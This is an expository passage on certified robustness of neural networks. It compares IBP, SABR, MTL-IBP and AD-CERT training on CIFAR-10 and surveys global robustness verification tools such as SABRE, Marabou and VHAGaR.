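Pure IBP training reduces this upper bound directly. It favours weights that keep the intervals narrow from layer to layer, so even a crude verifier can prove more. Narrow intervals are also less likely to include zero, which leaves fewer unstable ReLUs for a complete verifier to split.

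Strangely, tighter bounds make worse training losses. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites work that attributes this to the loss being less smooth, which makes it harder to minimise. But intervals grow with network depth, and training that shrinks them too strongly also suppresses useful features. Recent methods therefore weaken the interval bound propagation (IBP) loss in one of two ways.

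SABR uses a smaller box. An attack first finds a bad input, and IBP then computes bounds for a small box around it that lies entirely within the original one. MTL-IBP keeps the full box but mixes the two losses, with a weight w between 0 and 1:

MTL-IBP loss = w × IBP loss + (1 − w) × attack loss

The two-input network from the worked example shows the effect. At ε = 0.3 its true smallest margin is 0.4, but IBP gives a lower bound of −0.2. Suppose an attack finds the worst point (0.7, 0), and SABR uses a box of radius 0.1 centred on (0.8, 0). For that box, IBP's lower bound is 0.2.

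| Loss | Margin used | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.4 | 0.51 |
| SABR | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| MTL-IBP, w = 0.5 | both 0.4 and −0.2 | 0.66 |
| IBP | −0.2 | 0.80 |

The true worst-case loss here is 0.51, so IBP training would heavily penalize a network that is already robust, while SABR and MTL-IBP would penalize it less. In other cases, SABR and MTL-IBP losses can fall below the true worst case, so a low loss alone doesn't prove that a network is robust. The certificates are still sound because a separate verifier checks the trained network.

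### The price in accuracy

In 2021 Urban and Miné judged that robust training significantly reduced accuracy. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) helps show how much has changed. Kaulen and colleagues point out that every method lets its user trade clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images classified correctly, against certified accuracy. Earlier papers usually reported one hand-picked compromise, but Kaulen and colleagues ran an automated search with 300 trials per method and setting, then compared each method's best compromises.

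The usual test is CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. These are results for networks of a similar seven-layer design, in percent:

| Training | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, published in 2021 | 66.84 | 52.85 | 48.94 | 34.97 |
| IBP, tuned by Kaulen and colleagues | 69.18 | 55.99 | 50.98 | 35.35 |
| MTL-IBP, tuned by Kaulen and colleagues | 79.87 | 64.54 | 54.18 | 35.27 |
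| AD-CERT, from Melis and colleagues | 79.21 | 65.08 | 53.69 | 35.84 |
| MTL-IBP, 2026 competition network | 83.54 | 66.04 | 57.19 | 35.49 |
| Adversarial training, from Melis and colleagues | 88.67 | about 0 | 73.55 | about 0 |

At the smaller radius, clean accuracy has risen by almost 17 percentage points since 2021 and certified accuracy by 13. At 8/255, clean accuracy has risen by about eight points, but certified accuracy has barely changed. Plain IBP and MTL-IBP have similar certified accuracy at 8/255. The gap between 35.35% and 35.27% is well within the variation of up to half a point that Kaulen and colleagues saw when they retrained the same configuration.

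Even these figures somewhat overstate how well the methods perform. Kaulen and colleagues chose their training settings by looking at results on the test images, so some settings will suit those images by luck. They call this habit in the field "clearly problematic". When they tuned on separate images, the results were worse for every method across the whole range of trade-offs at 2/255, and almost always worse at 8/255.

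The adversarially trained network is the most useful comparison because it resists attacks well. At 2/255, a strong set of attacks failed on 72.41% of the test images. Yet given 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier couldn't prove robustness for any of the first ten. Ten images are a small sample, but Melis and colleagues got the same result in all five of their settings, for a total of 50 failed attempts. They then used this network as a teacher for AD-CERT, which combines the IBP loss with a term that trains the new network to imitate the teacher's outputs. The new network's clean accuracy was 9 points lower than the teacher's at 2/255 and 20 points lower at 8/255, but it could be certified on much of the test set.

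Training without attacks or bounds does worse still on robustness. Melis and colleagues trained one network to imitate a robust teacher on unaltered images only. The network reached a clean accuracy of 81.32%, but at 8/255 the attacks failed on only 0.52% of images, so its certified accuracy can't exceed 0.52% with any verifier.

The loss of clean accuracy also depends on the task. On handwritten digits, AD-CERT lost less than one point. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs, the best trade-offs that Kaulen and colleagues found for MTL-IBP at ε = 1/255 had about 40% clean accuracy and 31% certified accuracy. A different architecture can help at larger radii. SortNet, whose design limits how much its output can change when its input does, reaches 40.39% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but its 56.94% at 2/255 is comparatively low.

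Certified training doesn't make complete verification fast either. Ladner and colleagues report that on the competition network for 2/255, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 6.58% of the 10,000 test images within 1,000 seconds each. On a wider version of the same network, with 85.37% clean and 60.28% certified accuracy, it failed to settle 14.33%. If the wider network were robust on all of those unsettled images, it would be robust on 74.61% of the test set, more than the smaller one could be, and it is not yet known which of the two is more robust.

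At a radius of 8/255, the verifier timed out on only about 1.3% of images. A perfect verifier could therefore raise certified accuracy from 35.49% to at most 36.83%, so the networks themselves keep the figure low at that radius.

Progress on the hard cases is possible but takes a lot of computation. The competition included 60 of them, ten from each of six networks, chosen so that 18 had previously timed out. With an average of six minutes per instance, α,β-CROWN settled 38. Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours verifying their selected MTL-IBP networks at 2/255. Cutting the limit per image from 1,000 to 100 seconds reduced this to 208 hours and left the best compromises unchanged, so they recommend developing networks that are quick to verify rather than allowing ever longer timeouts.

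Raising certified accuracy from 64.54% to 66.04% at 2/255 certifies 150 more images out of 10,000, but it doesn't widen the specification, because each certificate still covers a box of the same size.

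## Can robustness be proved for all inputs instead of one at a time?

The global robustness that Urban and Miné recommended for safety-critical uses would also cover inputs that nobody has verified individually. No useful classifier can meet the obvious definition of it, which is local robustness around every possible input.

The two-neuron network from the worked example shows why. It outputs A when m = h₁ + h₂ − 1 is positive and B otherwise. At (0.51, 0), m is 0.02 and the answer is A. At (0.49, 0), m is −0.02 and the answer is B. The demand fails for ε = 0.02 and for any smaller ε, because two points on either side of (0.5, 0) can be arbitrarily close together. Any network that gives more than one answer over a continuous range of inputs has a decision boundary like this. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*,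 note that only a degenerate network, which gives every input the same label, would pass.

### Limiting how far the output moves

One repair ignores the answer and limits how much the numbers behind it can change. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, use this version. Write s(x) for one of the network's outputs and Ω for a box of permitted inputs. The network is globally robust for that output if

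|s(x) − s(x′)| ≤ δ for all x and x′ in Ω such that ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε

This definition does not treat decision boundaries differently from other regions. The margin m changes by only 0.04 between the two points above. The definition suits controllers, which output quantities rather than classes. Fukuda and colleagues give the example of adaptive cruise control, where similar readings should not lead to drastically different actions.

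Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, object that a limit on the change in a classifier's scores doesn't capture what users want, which is an unchanged answer. But combining the limit with the margin gives a statement about answers. If changing an input by up to ε never moves the margin by more than δ, then any input with a margin above δ keeps its answer.

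In the two-neuron network, the smallest valid δ is 2ε. The input (1, 0) has a margin of 1, so its answer is stable for every radius below 0.5, which matches the exact local result. Once a global proof exists, certifying a new input only requires running the network once and comparing the input's margin with δ, with no need to run a verifier on that input.

### Comparing two copies of the network

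The definition compares two runs of a network, but an ordinary verifier analyzes only one. The usual solution is to join two copies of the network into a larger one, require their inputs to be within ε of each other, and search for a pair of inputs whose outputs differ by more than δ. VNN-LIB 2.0 can express such queries directly, and Ladner and colleagues list 50 monotonicity problems for ACAS Xu that the 2026 competition offered only in that format.

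Bounding each copy separately gives poor results. If x₁ and x₂ both range from −1 to 1, the margin ranges from −1 to 1, so subtracting one copy's range from the other's allows a difference of 2 however small ε is. Verifiers therefore also track the difference between the copies at each neuron. In the example, write Δ for such a difference:

1. Δx₁ and Δx₂ lie in [−ε, ε].
2. The differences in x₁ + x₂ and in x₁ − x₂ both lie in [−2ε, 2ε].
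3. A ReLU never enlarges a difference or reverses its sign, so Δh₁ and Δh₂ also lie in [−2ε, 2ε].
4. Adding them puts Δm in [−4ε, 4ε].

This proves δ = 4ε, twice the true value. The intervals don't capture how the neurons' changes are related, just as IBP's didn't for a single run. Δh₁ and Δh₂ can't both reach 2ε at once, because the first requires x₂ to rise and the second requires it to fall.

RaVeN, an earlier tool, replaces the intervals with straight lines. If the difference d going into a ReLU lies between −2ε and 2ε, the difference coming out is at most d/2 + ε. Adding the bounds for the two neurons cancels Δx₂ and leaves Δx₁ + 2ε, which is at most 3ε.

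Fukuda and colleagues' tool, SABRE, closes the remaining gap by branch and bound. It splits on whether d is positive or negative, rather than on whether a ReLU is on or off. The outgoing difference lies between 0 and d if d is positive, and between d and 0 if d is negative. When both neurons have a positive d, Δm is at most 2Δx₁, and so at most 2ε. When only one does, that neuron contributes at most 2ε and the other contributes at most 0. When neither does, Δm cannot be positive. This split therefore gives a bound of exactly 2ε here.

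Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 problems, with time limits from seven minutes to two hours. SABRE runs RaVeN first and splits only if RaVeN fails. For comparison, they also tried two variants of splitting on whether individual ReLUs are on or off. The table gives the better variant for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Neurons | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Added by on/off splits | Added by SABRE |
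|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 42 | 12 | 67 |
| Digits, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 27 | 54 |
| Digits, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 8 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 31 | 23 |
| Traffic signs | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 24 | 33 |

RaVeN solved 115 problems and SABRE another 204, which leaves 498 unsolved. SABRE chooses which neuron to split by estimating how much each possible split would tighten the final bound. When Fukuda and colleagues chose neurons at random instead, the number of additional problems solved fell from 204 to 116. On the photographs, on/off splits did better overall, mainly because they added 16 solutions at ε = 1/256, while SABRE added 5. At ε = 3/256, SABRE added 8 and on/off splits added 4. Fukuda and colleagues point out that the photograph network has many more unstable ReLUs than the others, so each of SABRE's splits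 improves the bound only slightly.

SABRE is also incomplete. If a ReLU receives inputs that differ by 0.1, its outputs differ by 0.1 when the ReLU is on in both copies, by 0 when it is off in both, and by something in between when it is on in only one. The sign of the difference doesn't determine which case applies, so SABRE can split every difference in the network by sign and still raise a false alarm.

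In these results, "global" robustness means robustness throughout an input region Ω. For ACAS Xu, Ω comes from the operating ranges in the original benchmark. For the image networks, Ω is a box reaching at most 12/256 from one chosen image. A proof covers every close pair of inputs inside that box, but it doesn't extend to a different photograph.

### Exempting uncertain inputs

Athavale and colleagues keep the requirement that the answer stay the same, but they drop it for inputs near a decision boundary. They measure confidence by the highest probability that the network's softmax layer assigns to any class. For a chosen threshold κ, the property is

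if x and x′ are within ε and confidence(x) > κ, then f(x) = f(x′)

The idea of exempting uncertain inputs dates back to at least 2017. Urban and Miné describe a method published that year by Cheng and colleagues, which bounded global robustness for networks with at most 60 inputs and 70 hidden neurons. The method sometimes needed a high confidence setting to finish.

Athavale and colleagues check their property by giving two copies of a network to the verifier Marabou. Marabou needs functions made of straight pieces, so they approximate softmax using a curve with 35 straight segments. To allow for the error, they have to prove the property at a lower threshold than the one they want to guarantee. With n classes, the required allowance is

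(n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)² + 0.01

This is only 0.01 for two classes but 0.51 for ten, which is more than half of the confidence scale. The method is therefore much better suited to yes-or-no decisions than to recognising ten digits.

They trained four networks of up to 50 neurons on tables of personal data. For the network that rates credit risk, Marabou found counterexamples at thresholds below 0.7 and proved robustness above 0.75, even for large input distances. Marabou proved the other three networks robust at a threshold of 0.5, taking at most 50 seconds per query.

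Those three proofs may be weaker than they look. Two of the networks predict whether someone earns over $50,000 and whether a law student will pass the bar exam. With two classes, the higher probability is never below 0.5, so the threshold exempts almost nobody. By the boundary argument, a network can pass such a test only if its confidence stays close to 0.5 all around the boundary or if it has hardly any boundary. For example, a network that predicted that every student would pass the bar exam would be perfectly robust because it would have no boundary.

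The same method can prove fairness, meaning that changing a sensitive attribute such as gender does not change the answer. Marabou proved this for the credit network in about ten seconds each for gender and age. On data from COMPAS, a program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend, it found counterexamples for gender at every confidence threshold. For ethnicity, it still found one at 0.99. It proved fairness at 0.999 after 171 minutes, but that proof applies only to people for whom the network is more than 99.9% confident.

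Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen instead compute the lowest confidence threshold that guarantees robustness. They measure confidence by the margin, so they don't need softmax. Their tool, VHAGaR, bounds the threshold from below and above. If an attack changes the answer on an input with a margin of 5, the threshold must be above 5. If the solver proves that no permitted change can alter the answer on any input with a margin of 7 or more, the threshold is at most 7. The user can stop the tool at any time and still have a sound upper bound.

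They tested VHAGaR on fully connected and convolutional classifiers of digits, clothing and small photographs. After three hours, the two bounds were 1.9 apart on average, compared with 154.7 for Marabou, and VHAGaR was about 130 times faster. In one test, the permitted change was a black square of three by three pixels in the middle of the image. VHAGaR found the exact confidence threshold above which the square cannot change the network's answer from 2 to 3. Testing samples of images gave a threshold about three times too low, so a user relying on it would trust answers that the square can still change.

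### The cost of a larger input space

Urban and Miné had already seen that global proofs can take a long time. Their review describes Libra, a tool that Urban and colleagues built to check fairness for all inputs in a chosen space. Libra divides the space into parts and uses a fast analysis to group the parts that share a pattern of active ReLUs. A more precise analysis then works backwards from the outputs to find the parts where a sensitive attribute changes the answer. Libra could take a few days for a network with 20 hidden neurons over its full input space, but only about three hours for one with 1,280 hidden neurons over a fraction of its space. Urban and Miné report that Tran and colleagues saw the same trend with large image classifiers.

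Larger regions are harder to verify because they make more ReLUs unstable. In the two-neuron network, neither ReLU is unstable within 0.3 of (1, 0), but both are over the square from −1 to 1. Fukuda and colleagues measured the effect on two copies of a network with 2,068 ReLUs in total. The average number of unstable ReLUs rose from 17 when an eighth of the inputs could change to 406 when all of them could, and the number of problems SABRE solved fell from 41 to 24 out of 45. Comparing two copies adds to the difficulty, since k unstable ReLUs in each copy allow up to 4ᵏ combinations instead of 2ᵏ.

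The number of inputs matters even more. Cutting the range of each input into ten parts gives 100 boxes for two inputs, a million for six, and 10⁷⁸⁴ for a digit image of 28 by 28 pixels. Good tools avoid most of this splitting, but proofs over the whole input space are still most practical for systems with few inputs.

Control systems are often like this. The competition benchmark Cersyve has twelve networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs, which describe the state of a physical system, such as its position and speed. The verifier has to prove properties over the whole state space. The networks include "neural certificates", which are learned functions, not proofs, that mark out a set of safe states. A verifier can try to prove that a controlled system that starts in that set never leaves it. The time limit for all twelve problems together was less than half an hour.

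Proving robustness for all inputs is still far from possible for image classifiers of realistic size. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, write that global verifiers cannot handle networks as large as local ones can, so designers usually estimate global robustness by verifying boxes around a set of test images. Their tool verifies similar boxes together, which cut the average time from 13 hours to 5. But the boxes cover very little of the input space. Even the two closest test images in the standard set of handwritten digits are 0.33 apart, so a box of the usual size around any test image contains no other.

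### Inputs that mean nothing

Nearly every possible image is noise, and a digit classifier arguably doesn't need to be robust on noise. This objection is weaker for a controller, because most combinations of position and speed within the permitted ranges can occur. Strange inputs also matter if a sensor breaks, but a robustness proof helps only a little then, because it shows that similar noise gets the same answer and that answer may still be dangerous.

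Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen accept that their property covers meaningless images, but reply that nobody has a formal description of the meaningful ones, and that a proof for all images also holds for those. The proof is sound, but it can be too cautious. If only noise can be flipped at high margins, the threshold will be higher than necessary for real images.

In *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) describe the meaningful inputs with a probabilistic program, which generates examples by making random choices. Their program draws handwritten characters from 50 classes by imitating how people write. The researchers estimate what share of these characters a network handles robustly. The guarantee is statistical, meaning that the estimate is close to the true share with high probability. If one could check each character exactly, about 740 would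 be enough to bring the estimate within five percentage points of the true share with 95% probability. Coming within one point would take 25 times as many.

Li and colleagues don't check each character exactly. They count it as robust if the share of altered versions that change the answer, among all those within the perturbation radius, is below a tolerance t. Such versions can be far too rare for ordinary sampling to find, so for 60 characters they used a method that moves step by step towards inputs with smaller margins. They then fitted a line to those results to predict the rest. With 800 characters, this took just under two hours for a network that ranks among the most accurate on this task:

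| Tolerance t | Characters counted as robust |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 95.0% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 86.4% |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 73.5% |

A certificate allows no counterexamples, and the share is still falling at the strictest tolerance in the table. An attacker can follow the slope of the margin instead of sampling at random, so even counterexamples that fill only 10⁻¹⁵ of a box may be easy to find. Li and colleagues argue that adding random noise to a network's inputs or calculations can protect it when counterexamples are this rare, but their estimate doesn't prove that this additional defence works. The estimate also relies on the fitted line, which they support with experiments but don't prove.

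The result also depends on the program that draws the characters. If real handwriting includes shapes that the program rarely produces, the estimate barely accounts for them. Handwriting is a favourable case because researchers had already built a good program for it. Writing one that generates every street scene a car might meet would be far harder.
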